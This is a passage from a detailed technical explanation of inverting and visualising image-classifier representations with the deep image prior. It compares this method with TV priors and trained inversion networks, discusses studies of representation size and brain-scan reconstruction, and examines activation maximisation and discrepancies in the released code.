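$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} = 2\,J^\top A^\top \big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\big), \qquad A = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

J is the generator's Jacobian from the previous section. A is the classifier's Jacobian, with a row for each activation and a column for each pixel value. At fc6, A has 4,096 rows, far fewer than the number of pixel values, so the classifier provides no correction in most directions at any given step, as with fc8 earlier. The result in those directions depends on the generator's random starting picture and on how its weights link pixels.

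### The published settings

Ulyanov and colleagues use a different generator for inversion than for most of their restoration work:

| Setting | Inversion | Default for restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Code tensor z | 32 channels, uniform between 0 and 0.1 | the same |
| Channels per level, finest first | 16, 32, 64, 128, 128, 128 | 128 at all five levels |
| Filter width, finest first | 7, 7, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 3 at all levels |
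| Skip connections | 4 channels | 4 channels |
| Upsampling | nearest-neighbour | bilinear |
| Fresh noise added to z | none listed | standard deviation 1/30 |
| Adam learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Steps | 3,100 (AlexNet), 10,000 (VGG-19) | 2,000 |

They don't give reasons for these values, so the explanations below are inferences from how the parts work.

The random values in z give each position a different pattern for the filters to work on. Because z is fixed, any structure that appears during the search must come from changes in the weights.

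The sixth level shrinks a 256×256 grid to 4×4 at the generator's deepest point, where each position corresponds to a 64×64 block of the picture. This lets the generator coordinate structures as large as an animal's body. Deeper generators also did better at hole-filling. The finest level has only 16 channels instead of 128, which leaves less capacity for pixel-sized detail. The wide filters at that level also discourage such detail, since a 7×7 filter combines 49 neighbouring positions and a 3×3 filter only 9. On the 4×4 grid, most of a wide filter would fall outside the grid.

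Two of the choices let some fine detail through. The skip connections carry a little small-scale structure past the deep levels. Nearest-neighbour upsampling weakens high spatial frequencies less than bilinear upsampling does, so it should give crisper edges.

The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can move from their random initial values, and that distance is part of the prior. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a weight can move by at most about 3 in 3,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and about 20 in 2,000 steps at 0.01. In practice, weights move back and forth and end up much closer to where they started. For VGG-19 the limit is about 10, so the weights could move further, and had more steps, to match a deeper classifier.

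### A network trained to do the inversion

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, avoid the search altogether. They train a second network, here called g, which takes a representation as its input and returns an image in a single pass. For every photograph x in the ImageNet training set, they compute Φ(x) and adjust the weights of g to reduce

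$$\|x - g(\Phi(x))\|^2$$

A separate network was trained to invert each layer of AlexNet. The one for fc8 has three fully connected layers, whose output forms a 4×4 grid, followed by five convolutional layers that each double the grid's width and height, ending at 128×128 pixels. Training took between 15 and 60 passes through the data. After that, an inversion takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 6 seconds for a TV search and several minutes for a deep image prior.

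The trained network's pictures are blurred because this loss compares two images, whereas the deep image prior's loss compares two representations. Suppose a two-pixel classifier computes Φ(x) = |x₁ − x₂|, which measures the strength of an edge but not which side is brighter. Suppose also that (10, 0) and (0, 10) are the only training images with the value 10, and that they are equally common. If g returns (10, 0) for this value, its squared error is 0 half the time and 200 the other half, so 100 on average. If it returns (5, 5), the error is always 50, so training leads to the uniform grey image.

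In general, the squared error is smallest when

$$g(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \phi\,]$$

This is the average of all natural images that have the representation φ, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the expected pre-image, although it may not be a pre-image. In the example, the average is (5, 5), which has an edge strength of 0 instead of 10. A deep image prior can bring its own loss to zero only with an image whose two pixels differ by 10. Such an image keeps the edge but may have the bright pixel on the wrong side.

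The blur therefore indicates how much the natural candidates differ. Where g's output is sharp, they largely agree. A crisp image from a deep image prior does not show which details are certain. Some of the blur, however, comes from enlarging a 128×128 picture to AlexNet's input size.

During training, g also learns what photographs usually look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks to invert HOG, an older hand-designed description of the edges in an image. They computed it from greyscale copies, so it contained no colour, but the reconstructions were in colour. Sky, sea, grass and trees were often the right colour, though an object was occasionally the wrong one. The colours can only have come from what g had learned about other photographs. For the fully connected layers of AlexNet, g even turned randomly generated activations into somewhat realistic pictures. Ulyanov and colleagues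 use an untrained generator to avoid this learned bias.

### AlexNet and VGG-19, layer by layer

Ulyanov and colleagues inverted all eight layers of AlexNet for a single photograph, using the deep image prior, the TV prior and the trained networks of Dosovitskiy and Brox.

The convolutional layers are easy to invert. With the TV prior, Mahendran and Vedaldi had already obtained faithful copies of the photograph from all five, though the copies became fuzzier from conv1 to conv5. The trained networks also return images very close to the original and lose fine detail gradually. Because these layers still contain so much of the photograph, the prior mainly affects how clean the picture looks. Ulyanov and colleagues find the deep image prior's pictures much clearer than those made with TV.

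The methods diverge from fc6 onwards. The trained network's pixel error roughly doubles between conv5 and fc6. Its images from fc6 to fc8 are blurred but preserve the colours and approximate position of objects. Ulyanov and colleagues say the TV images at fc6 and fc7 are noisy, while those from the deep image prior are often still interpretable, which they regard as the most striking difference in the comparison. They also judge the deep image prior's images more informative than the trained network's, which have "a clear tendency to regress to the mean", as expected with a squared error. They don't comment separately on fc8.

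For VGG-19, they inverted all 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers, again for one photograph, and compared the results only with the TV prior. They report an improvement too, but don't describe it layer by layer.

The size of the mismatch would not have revealed these differences. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured it for their TV inversions of 100 photographs. An error of 100% would mean that the inversion's representation is as far from the target as the representations of two different photographs typically are from each other:

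| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (%) | 10.0 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 8.5 |

The match is closest at fc8, where the images resemble the photograph least. It is worst at conv5, even though that layer still yields a recognisable copy. The match worsens abruptly there partly because the TV penalty is stronger from that layer on.

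### What a clear or unclear image means at fc6 and fc7

Suppose that the deep image prior returns a recognisable dog from fc7. The untrained generator may have supplied the smooth fur, but the dog must have come through the classifier. (Measurements from 2025, which the next section covers, bear on how large the generator's share is.)

Even the dog in the reconstruction may differ from the one in the photograph. The classifier's weights contain a good deal of information about what muzzles and ears look like, so if the activations at fc7 indicate a muzzle, the search will produce some muzzle that satisfies the classifier's filters. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw something similar with the TV prior when inverting the fully connected layers, which gave arrangements of parts that resembled those in the photograph but were not identical. A clear image therefore supports the claim that fc7 distinguishes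 a dog from other things, but it supports claims about this particular dog only where it matches the photograph.

An unclear image is much weaker evidence about what the layer preserves. The layer may have discarded the information, but the prior may also be unsuitable, or the search may have stopped too far from a match. The results at fc6 show that the prior can be at fault, because TV gave noise and the deep image prior gave something readable for the same layer of the same kind of classifier. Mahendran and Vedaldi had concluded from the lack of detail in their deepest reconstructions that the classifier captures "just a sketch" of the objects. That conclusion now looks too strong, since the TV penalty caused some of the loss of detail.

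The upper layers also preserve some colour information, although Dosovitskiy and Brox note that colours and positions are completely lost in the TV images from those layers. They took a photograph of a red apple, changed its hue to green and to blue, and inverted the fc8 representation of each version. The trained network recovered the right colour. Blue apples are too rare in photographs for this to be an educated guess, so the 1,000 logits must still have contained the colour.

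Setting the five largest activations in fc8 to zero changed the reconstruction little, so most of the information about the picture is spread over the hundreds of classes to which the classifier assigns low probability. A search that ends with a small remaining mismatch could miss some of this information. That might explain the lost colours in the TV images, though this is only a guess.

Information may be missing from fc6 because 4,096 numbers are too few to describe the photograph, or because AlexNet's training removed what classification didn't need. To separate the two, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's weights together with the inverting network, solely to reproduce images. The layers kept their sizes, but reconstructions from the upper layers became much better, and those from conv5 were almost perfect. Most of the information missing from an ordinary inversion of these layers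 is therefore missing because AlexNet was trained to classify.

They also tested how fc6 stores a picture by replacing every positive activation with the same fixed value, keeping only the information about which neurons were active. The reconstruction hardly changed, whereas switching off a random half of the neurons damaged it. Inversion by search has to match the exact values as well, so part of its loss measures differences that barely affect the trained network's reconstructions.

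### One image is one of many

The search has to run several times, each time with new random values for z and θ, to show what the layer ignores. A reader can't tell from a single inversion which details the representation required. If two runs match the representation equally well but the fox faces left in one and right in the other, the layer does not record the direction.

Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with the TV prior, starting from different noise. From conv5 upwards, their reconstructions of the same photograph differ by increasingly large deformations. For a photograph of a flamingo, the images from fc7 (after the rectifier) and fc8 contain several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. This can be compatible with the finding that objects stay roughly in place in the trained network's images, because what a layer seems to ignore depends on which images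 count as candidates. An image with three flamingos can come close to the right activations, but such images are rare among photographs, so they hardly affect the average that the trained network has learned.

Even with multiple runs, the generator reaches only part of the pre-image within 3,100 steps, so the variation between runs is a lower bound on what the layer discards. Details that stay the same in every run may be encoded by the layer, or the generator may tend to produce them whatever the target. Repeating the runs with a different generator, for example one with fewer levels or bilinear upsampling, would help to distinguish these cases. The comparison by Ulyanov and colleagues has one image per layer and method, so it demonstrates how legible an inversion can be but provides very little evidence about invariance.

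### How good the comparison is

The evidence for the deep image prior in inversion is a visual comparison on one photograph for AlexNet and one for VGG-19, with no numerical score or panel of viewers. The researchers describe the difference from TV at fc6 and fc7 as large, and a large effect needs fewer examples than a small one. But a single photograph can't show how often the method gives a readable result, and "often still interpretable" doesn't give a rate.

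A score would have been difficult to choose. Dosovitskiy and Brox measure the distance to the photograph in pixels, which their networks are designed to minimise. Even at the lower layers, where the TV images look somewhat sharper, they score much worse on this measure because colours and small details are slightly out of place. Mahendran and Vedaldi measure the distance between representations, which favours methods that search for a match. Neither distance measures whether a person can make sense of the picture. The distance between representations would still have been worth reporting for all three methods, because it would have shown whether the more readable images fit the representation as well as the noisy ones.

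The methods may not have been compared on equal terms either. Dosovitskiy and Brox use "conv5" to mean the 9,216 activations after the rectifier and max-pooling, whereas the convolution itself outputs 43,264 values. Ulyanov and colleagues appear to match the convolution's output, in which case their search had more than four times as many values to work from, although both papers call the layer "conv5". The gap is smaller at fc6 and fc7, where the two sets of values differ only by the rectifier, which removes the negative ones. It is also unclear which version of the TV method Ulyanov and colleagues used. Their text refers to the 2016 version, which adds random shifts, but the caption of the AlexNet comparison cites the original.

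The most important gap in the comparison is that it omits a stronger version of the trained networks, which the same two researchers had published by the time of the 2020 paper. This version is trained to match images by their activations in a network as well as by their pixels. It also uses a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Ulyanov and colleagues acknowledge that these changes clearly improved the results, but they left the stronger version out because their goal was to show what a prior can achieve without a training set.

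That is a fair reason if the claim is only that an untrained generator can produce readable inversions, which the images support. It doesn't establish the broader claim that the deep image prior gives more informative inversions than a learned prior. The weakness they point to in the trained networks, regression to the mean, comes from the squared-error loss. A network trained on the same photographs with a different loss needn't have it.

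## How much of a recovered image comes from the prior

Researchers who choose an untrained generator over a trained one usually want to keep bias out of the recovered image. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025; ICLR 2026) chose the deep image prior because it makes minimal assumptions about images. Their paper, *Readout Representation*, studies how much image and language networks preserve about their inputs. Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025) call the deep image prior a "weak image prior" in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*.

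An untrained generator has no bias from a training set, but it still favours smooth, self-similar images. Ulyanov and colleagues acknowledge that it is handcrafted. Its architecture also reflects some knowledge of photographs, because people compare designs by how well they restore photographs.

These preferences are hard to notice because they are often right, so a recovered image can be close to the original even in details that the representation didn't preserve. For the earlier two-pixel classifier, Φ(x) = x₁, the search through the generator ended at (10, 9.80). This is almost perfect if the photograph was (10, 10), although the representation contains nothing about the second pixel. The search would return the same image for the photograph (10, 0), and the second pixel would then be badly wrong.

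### The same layer with different priors

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, inverted layers of VGG-19 for three images, using three search methods. The first adjusted the pixels directly. The second used a deep image prior, adjusting both the code tensor and the generator's weights. The third used a generator already trained on natural images, keeping its weights fixed and adjusting only its input.

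With pixels alone, the images could be recovered with reasonable accuracy up to about the 11th of the 19 layers (conv4_3). The deep image prior extended this to the 13th layer (conv5_1), and the trained generator extended it to the 15th (conv5_3).

The classifier and the target activations were the same each time, so the extra depth came from the priors. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the layers preserve most of the image and that a suitable prior helps to recover it. The best argument for this is that no prior contains the particular photograph, so if the recovered animal has the right pose, information about the pose must have come through the classifier. But this applies only to details that the prior couldn't have guessed, and comparing three images by eye is not enough to identify those details.

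Kamitani and colleagues later cited this experiment as evidence that a weak prior can recover images from relatively high layers. Their examples go up to layer 15, where Shirakawa and colleagues had reported reasonable recovery only with the trained generator.

### Recovering an image from a noisy representation

Onoo and colleagues tested how much noise they could add to a representation before the image became unrecoverable. They sampled 64 photographs at random from ImageNet before starting the analysis. For each one, they computed a layer's activations, added Gaussian noise, inverted the result with a deep image prior and compared the recovered image with the original.

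They did this for all 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19 and for selected layers of several newer networks, including DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

Each search ran for 10,000 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly. The learning rate started at 0.0001 and fell steadily to zero. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, a weight can move by at most about 0.5 here, compared with about 10 in Ulyanov and colleagues' inversions of VGG-19. The generator therefore stays closer to its random start, which may make the prior stronger.

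The comparison uses *correlation distance*, which is 1 − r, where r is the ordinary correlation between two lists of numbers. It is 0 for two images that differ only in overall brightness and contrast, and about 1 for unrelated images. Adding noise of variance σ² to activations h moves them by a distance of about

$$c \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\mathrm{Var}(h)}}$$

so Onoo and colleagues could choose a distance and calculate the noise needed to reach it:

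$$\sigma^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(h)\left(\frac{1}{(1-c)^2} - 1\right)$$

They used ten distances between 0.1 and 0.99. A distance of 0.7 takes noise with about ten times the variance of the activations themselves.

The *representation size* of an image is the largest distance by which the activations can move while the recovered image stays within 0.1 of the original. If x̂(h′) is the image recovered from noisy activations h′, then

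$$r_x = \max\{\, d(h', \Phi(x)) \;:\; d(\hat{x}(h'), x) < 0.1 \,\}$$

where d is the correlation distance. In the lower layers of VGG-19, activations moved by as much as 0.7 still gave images within 0.1 of the original.

Redundancy is part of the explanation. At the standard input size, conv1_1 turns 150,528 pixel values into about 3.2 million activations, or about 21 for every pixel value. If 21 neurons each held a noisy copy of the same pixel value, averaging them would cut the variance of the noise by a factor of 21. Onoo and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 100 neurons that respond to overlapping ranges of a single quantity. In this model, many different noisy activity patterns lead back to the same input.

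The generator also removes noise, however, so it could be responsible for some of the recovery.

### Taking away the generator, then the classifier

In the first control, Onoo and colleagues removed the generator and adjusted the pixels directly, starting from random values and using a learning rate of 0.01. They used the same 64 images and the same VGG-19 layers. They show the results as images and curves but don't give representation sizes. According to a summary of *Readout Representation* on Papernotes, a website that digests conference papers, the qualitative trends were the same as with the generator.

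For the second control, they removed the classifier, added noise to the photograph's pixels, and fitted the generator to the noisy photograph, which amounts to ordinary denoising. A generator that copied its target would have a representation size of about 0.1, because the recovered image would be as far from the original as the noisy photograph is. The measured size was 0.32.

The table compares this with the classifier's layers. The number of activations per pixel value follows from VGG-19's architecture, and the noise strength from the formula above.

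| Values with added noise | Activations per pixel value | Representation size | Noise at that distance (1 = standard deviation of the values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no classifier | – | 0.32 ± 0.047 | 1.1 |
| conv1_1 | 21 | 0.81 ± 0.024 | 5.2 |
| conv2_1 | 11 | 0.78 ± 0.046 | 4.4 |
| conv3_1 | 5.3 | 0.73 ± 0.093 | 3.6 |
| conv4_1 | 2.7 | 0.40 ± 0.30 | 1.3 |
| conv5_1 | 0.67 | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 0.5 |

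In the first three blocks, the sizes are far above 0.32. Onoo and colleagues conclude that the generator alone can't explain them, and the control supports their conclusion.

The generator may still contribute substantially. In the second control, it tolerated noise of about 1.2 times the photograph's variance. With 21 noisy copies to average, the noise in each copy could be 21 times stronger, which corresponds to a distance of 0.80. The measured size for conv1_1 is 0.81, whereas the same calculation without the generator gives 0.59. Real neurons don't copy pixels, and the fit is looser at conv3_1, where the calculation gives 0.63 and the measured size is 0.73. Still, the calculation shows that redundancy could account for much of the recovery in the early layers, with the generator also making a large contribution.

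The late layers are harder to interpret. Results for conv4_1 vary widely and average only slightly above the pixel result, while conv5_1 is below it. The layer may have discarded the details, or the search may have failed to find a match. Pixel correlation is also a strict measure, since a recovered object that is slightly out of place can lower it a lot even when the picture looks good.

The second control also tests only one of the generator's two effects. Noisy pixels still provide a target value for every point in the image, so the generator only has to remove noise. At a late layer, it also has to fill in whatever the representation leaves undetermined, and this control can't measure how much of the picture comes from that. The VGG-19 experiments didn't include the fully connected layers, so Ulyanov and colleagues' most striking results, which came from fc6 and fc7, still have no such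 control.

Even when a late layer loses detail, training may not be the reason. Badger (2022) found that deeper layers represent the input less accurately even in untrained classifiers, because different inputs give nearly the same activations, and that training made the representations clearer. But *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* had earlier reported that inversions of untrained networks were statistically better than inversions of trained networks with the same architecture. Differences in the layers or search methods might explain the disagreement. In either case, a clear recovered image is not evidence that the classifier learned to preserve the details in that image.

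### Why images of noise have size zero

Onoo and colleagues also measured the representation size of four images with random values for every pixel. It was zero at every layer of VGG-19. They interpret this as a sign that the size depends on the kind of image and on how well the classifier has learned to represent it.

The generator's resistance to noise could produce the same result. In this experiment, the generator has to reproduce white noise, the kind of image it fits most slowly, with a very low learning rate. If it can't get within 0.1 of a noise image even when that image is the direct target, the size will be zero whatever the classifier does. This explanation is particularly plausible at conv1_1, where the activations very probably do contain the noise image, because the first layers of a classifier are almost exactly invertible.

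The October 2025 version of the paper does not separate the two causes, because it omits two controls for the noise images. Fitting the generator directly to those images, without the classifier, would show whether the generator can produce them at all under these settings. Searching over pixels would show whether the early layers determine the images.

According to Papernotes, the conference version adds a test on a VGG-19 with randomised weights, in which the difference between natural and noise images partly persisted. Papernotes attributes this to the classifier's architecture. The test suggests that training doesn't fully explain the difference, but if these inversions also used the deep image prior, the generator's architecture could be responsible instead.

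Onoo and colleagues also found that eight photographs VGG-19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes than eight it got wrong, especially in the deeper layers. They connect this to the classifier's performance, but a photograph of one clear object against a plain background may be easier both to classify and to generate. Measuring the representation sizes of these 16 photographs without the classifier would help to show whether this explains the difference.

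### Single-colour images from CLIP

With this method, Onoo and colleagues could recover images from strongly perturbed activations in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2. On CLIP, the search was unstable and often produced a single uniform colour, whichever layer they inverted. They report this in an appendix, but their main text lists CLIP alongside DINOv2 as a network that allows high-fidelity recovery. Both statements can be true only if a good share of the CLIP inversions avoided this failure.

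A uniform image more likely means that the search failed than that CLIP discarded the photograph. CLIP can match different photographs to different captions, so its representations must distinguish them, and a plain colour is very unlikely to match all of them well. An untrained generator fits uniform brightness very quickly, so the search could plausibly stall there, but Onoo and colleagues don't identify a cause.

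CLIP and DINOv2 are both vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, so the transformer design can't be the whole explanation. The control without a generator covers only VGG-19, so it is unknown whether a direct search over pixels would have worked on CLIP. Success on VGG-19 therefore doesn't guarantee that the deep image prior will work on a newer network.

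### Representations decoded from brain scans

Kamitani and colleagues study inversion to reconstruct what a person sees. They record brain activity with functional MRI while someone looks at a picture, use a regression model to predict a network's activations from the scan, and search for an image that produces those activations. The predicted activations contain errors, so it helps if images can still be recovered from inaccurate ones. Onoo and colleagues suggest that large representation sizes may explain why such reconstructions work, though they haven't tested this on brain data.

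Brain-to-image reconstruction usually relies on priors other than the deep image prior. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) describes the final step as a search over either pixels or the input of a pre-trained generator. Shirakawa and colleagues included the deep image prior in their comparison, but they used activations computed directly from photographs, so their results don't show how well it works with activations predicted from a brain scan.

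Other experiments by Shirakawa and colleagues show how much a powerful trained generator can supply. They shuffled the brain data in a test set so that the values of each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) no longer matched the images that had produced them. They fed the shuffled data into a published method that uses a text-to-image model, generated five images for each photograph and kept the one most similar to it. The results were still convincing. They attribute this partly to the selection and partly to the regression model, which had learned to predict activations close to those in its training set.

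An untrained generator couldn't have produced realistic scenes from shuffled data, but it does make smoother and less conspicuous additions of its own.

### Checks for a recovered image

One way to look for these additions is to change the prior while keeping the layer and target the same. A detail that appears with only one prior is suspect if the searches match the representation equally well. Agreement between results is more informative when the priors favour different image properties. TV and the deep image prior both favour smoothness, so a smooth patch of sky in both results could come from the priors or the photograph.

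Repeating an inversion with different seeds, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, is informative only if researchers show all the runs, because picking the best of five helped even shuffled brain data look convincing.

Fitting the generator directly to the original photograph, without the classifier, shows whether it can reproduce that photograph under the chosen settings. If it can't, we can learn little about the layer from a poor inversion. For late layers, Shirakawa and colleagues' shuffling suggests also inverting activations after shuffling each neuron's values across many photographs. This would keep each neuron's typical values but break the connection to any one photograph, so smooth shading or texture that still appears in the inversion can't be evidence about the original photograph.

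## Maximising the activation of one neuron

Activation maximisation with a deep image prior searches for the generator weights that make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \Phi(f_\theta(z))_m$$

As before, m is the index of the neuron. Unlike inversion, this search doesn't use a photograph, so everything in the resulting image comes from the classifier, the generator or the random numbers at the start.

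The classifier also constrains the image less than it does in inversion. An inversion of fc6 has to match 4,096 activations, whereas here only one activation has to increase. Very different images can give the same activation, so the prior determines more of the picture. An inversion is complete when the mismatch reaches zero, but maximisation has no natural end point because the activation can usually go a little higher.

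An unaided search tends to produce fine-grained patterns, as the "bell pepper" image showed. Fleuret notes in the lecture slides *Optimizing inputs* that high frequencies tend to activate neurons strongly. Cadena (2018) writes in *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs* that natural-looking results are hard to obtain for deep layers. The published experiments with the deep image prior all concern the deepest layer, fc8.

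### What to maximise

For the output neurons, Ulyanov and colleagues maximise the logit instead of the softmax probability. They don't explain why, but the softmax formula suggests a reason. The probability of a class rises when its own logit rises or when the other logits fall. For example, if three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.867. Raising its logit to 7 increases the probability to 0.980, and so does lowering the other two logits to 1 and −1. Maximising the "black swan" probability could therefore remove whatever looks like a goose without adding anything that looks like a black swan.

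The softmax also gives a very weak gradient at both ends of its range. The slope of a class's probability s with respect to its own logit is s(1 − s), which is about 0.001 when 1,000 classes are equally likely and 0.0001 when s is 99.99%. The Adam optimiser largely compensates for small gradients, so the weak gradient matters less here than with plain gradient ascent.

Maximising the logit has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the competing classes. If the logits change from (5, 3, 1) to (7, 8, 1), the first class's logit rises but its probability falls from 0.867 to 0.269. Black swans and geese have similar shapes, so an image that raises one of these logits probably raises the other too. One has to check the probability as well to find out whether the classifier would label the image a black swan.

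In a convolutional layer, each channel has a neuron at every position, and Ulyanov and colleagues define the target as the one in the centre. This neuron depends only on a patch of the image, which in AlexNet's conv3 is 99 pixels wide and covers about a fifth of the image. A direct search over the pixels would leave everything outside the patch unchanged, but the generator changes the rest of the image too, because the same weights produce all of it. Content outside the patch doesn't affect the neuron, so it can't be evidence of what the neuron responds to.

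Another possibility, which Fleuret also mentions, is to add up the activations of a whole channel. More generally, the sum can cover any window W of positions:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{(i,j) \in W} \Phi(f_\theta(z))_{m,i,j}$$

Maximising the activation of a whole channel rewards a pattern for appearing at many positions, so the image is likely to contain many copies of it. Maximising a single neuron rewards only one copy.

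In any layer with a rectifier, the search should maximise the activation before the rectifier. If the neuron is inactive for the starting image, its value after the rectifier is zero and stays zero under small changes to the image, so the gradient is zero and the search can't start.

### The search step by step

The search resembles the one for inversion:

1. Choose a neuron and remove the classifier's later layers, including the softmax.
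2. Set z and θ to random values, as for inversion.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to z.
4. Run the generator. Its last operation, a sigmoid, brings every pixel value between 0 and 1.
5. Crop the 256×256 image to the classifier's input size, rescale the pixel values to between 0 and 255, and subtract the average colour.
6. Run the classifier and read the neuron's activation.
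7. Backpropagate and change θ as in inversion, but to raise the activation instead of reducing a mismatch.
8. Return to step 3 until 3,100 steps are over, and keep the last image.

The sigmoid in step 4 turns the generator's unbounded output u into a pixel value p:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Without the sigmoid, the activation may have no maximum, because ever brighter pixels could keep raising it. The sigmoid limits the pixel values, which gives the activation an upper limit. It also makes pixel values change more slowly as they approach black or white. Its slope at pixel value p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.0099 for one at 0.99, so the same small change in the input u has about 25 times less effect on the nearly white pixel.

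The noise in step 3 is stronger than it looks. The values in z, spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, have a standard deviation of only 0.029, so just over half of the variance in the generator's input is new at every step. In effect, the search maximises an average over many noisy inputs:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\,\Phi(f_\theta(z + \varepsilon))_m\,\big]$$

Image detail that depends on the exact values in z changes from step to step, so it can't raise the activation reliably. This should discourage some of the precisely arranged pixel patterns that a direct search finds, although Ulyanov and colleagues don't report a comparison with and without noise for this task.

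Ulyanov and colleagues use the same number of steps and learning rate (0.001) as for inverting AlexNet, but some other settings favour smoother images. They list no noise for inversion. They also replace nearest-neighbour upsampling with bilinear upsampling, which weakens fine detail more, and leave out the skip connection at the finest level, which in inversion carries the code tensor to the last layers at full resolution.

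They don't give reasons for these changes, but the difference between the tasks may explain them. In inversion, the target activations can contain fine detail from the photograph that is worth reproducing. Activation maximisation has no photograph to reproduce, and the unwanted patterns appear in the fine detail.

### Differences between the paper and the released code

Ulyanov and colleagues also released a notebook, a file of runnable code, for their activation-maximisation images. It doesn't fully agree with the journal version of the paper:

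| Setting | Journal version | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Target in fc8 | highest possible logit | logit of 300 |
| Target in a convolutional layer | central position | sum over a window |
| Adam learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 for fc8, 0.001 for other layers |
| Steps | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Noise added to z | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Upsampling | bilinear | bilinear |
| Downsampling | filters with a stride of 2 | average pooling |
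| Padding at the edges | zeros | reflection |
| Filter width when shrinking, finest first | 5, 3, 5, 5, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 5, 5, 3, 5 |
| Filter width when enlarging, finest first | 5, 3, 5, 5, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3 |
| Skip channels, finest first | 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

The paper lists only five values for the skip channels, but the generator has six levels, so the six values in the notebook are probably the intended ones. The type of downsampling shouldn't matter much, since Ulyanov and colleagues tried several and found no consistent difference.

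The learning rate could matter more. At 0.01, the weights can move up to ten times as far from their starting values as at 0.001, so the notebook's prior on class images may be weaker than the paper's.

For fc8, the notebook doesn't strictly maximise the logit. It minimises

$$|\,300 - \Phi(f_\theta(z))_m\,|$$

Below 300, this pushes the logit up exactly as maximisation would. Above 300, it pushes the logit back down, so 300 acts as a ceiling. Ulyanov and colleagues don't report the logits of their images, so it is unclear whether the logit ever reached 300.

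For convolutional layers, the notebook sums a channel's activations over a window. The default window setting is 20, which the code counts in each direction from the centre, so the window is 40×40. This fits inside the 55×55 grid of AlexNet's conv1, but covers the entire channel in conv3 to conv5, where the grids are 13×13.

For conv2, the same setting selects the wrong part of the grid. The grid is 27×27, so the window's starting row and column are both −7, outside the grid. Python counts negative indices from the end, so the code sums the 7×7 block in the bottom right corner. The setting recommended in a notebook comment for a single neuron is 1, but this selects a 2×2 block. To follow the paper's definition, a user would have to change the code to read only the central position.

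The notebook also has an option to add noise to the generator's weights, which is switched on but does nothing. For each set of filters, a loop calculates the weights plus noise at 2% of their standard deviation, but assigns the result to a temporary variable instead of writing it back to the generator. Only the noise added to z has an effect.

The padding affects the edges of the picture. A filter near the border needs values from beyond it, which the code can set to zero or mirror from inside the image. Zeros make the border distinguishable from the interior, so the generator can more easily treat the two differently.

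According to the notes that accompany the code, its settings produced the figures, but the paper lists different settings for the same figures. At most one set can be correct, so anyone trying to reproduce the images should run both. The notes also describe most of the settings as far from optimal.

### How much a fine pattern can still contribute

The two-pixel generator from earlier shows what the prior does to the unwanted patterns. Its gain is 1 for the smooth pattern (1, 1) and 0.01 for the alternating pattern (1, −1). Suppose a neuron responds to the sum of the two pixels with a weight of 1 and to their difference with a weight of 5:

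$$\Phi(x) = 1 \cdot (x_1 + x_2) + 5 \cdot (x_1 - x_2) = 6x_1 - 4x_2$$

The gradient is (6, −4). A direct search with a step size of 0.5 moves from (0, 0) to (3, −2), where the activation is 26. The sum of the pixels contributes 1 and their difference contributes 25, so 96% of the increase comes from the alternating pattern.

The generator multiplies the gradient by JJᵀ, the matrix that describes how its weights link the pixels. This gives (1.05, 0.95), and the same step size leads to (0.525, 0.475). The activation there is only 1.25, of which the sum contributes 1 and the difference 0.25, so the alternating pattern's share has dropped to 20%.

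If the neuron weights the difference by 20 instead of 5, the alternating pattern dominates again:

| Weight on the difference | Search over | Image after one step | Activation | Share from the alternating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | pixels | (3, −2) | 26 | 96% |
| 5 | generator weights | (0.525, 0.475) | 1.25 | 20% |
| 20 | pixels | (10.5, −9.5) | 401 | 99.8% |
| 20 | generator weights | (0.6, 0.4) | 5 | 80% |

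In general, if the neuron gives pattern i a weight of wᵢ and the generator gives it a gain of λᵢ, the pattern's share of the increase is

$$\frac{\lambda_i w_i^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j w_j^2}$$

A larger weight makes the search add more of the pattern and makes the neuron respond more strongly to what is added. The effect therefore grows with the square of the weight but only in proportion to the gain, so a weight 10 times larger cancels out a gain 100 times smaller. In the small network that Alkhouri and colleagues measured, a weight about 63 times larger would make up for the difference between the largest and smallest gains.

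The image (0.6, 0.4) would look like a fairly even grey, yet most of its activation comes from the slight difference between its pixels. A direct search, by contrast, produces an alternating pattern that is easy to see. The prior therefore reduces the contribution of fine patterns but doesn't exclude them, and because it also makes them harder to notice, much of a clean image's activation can still come from a pattern that a viewer would overlook.

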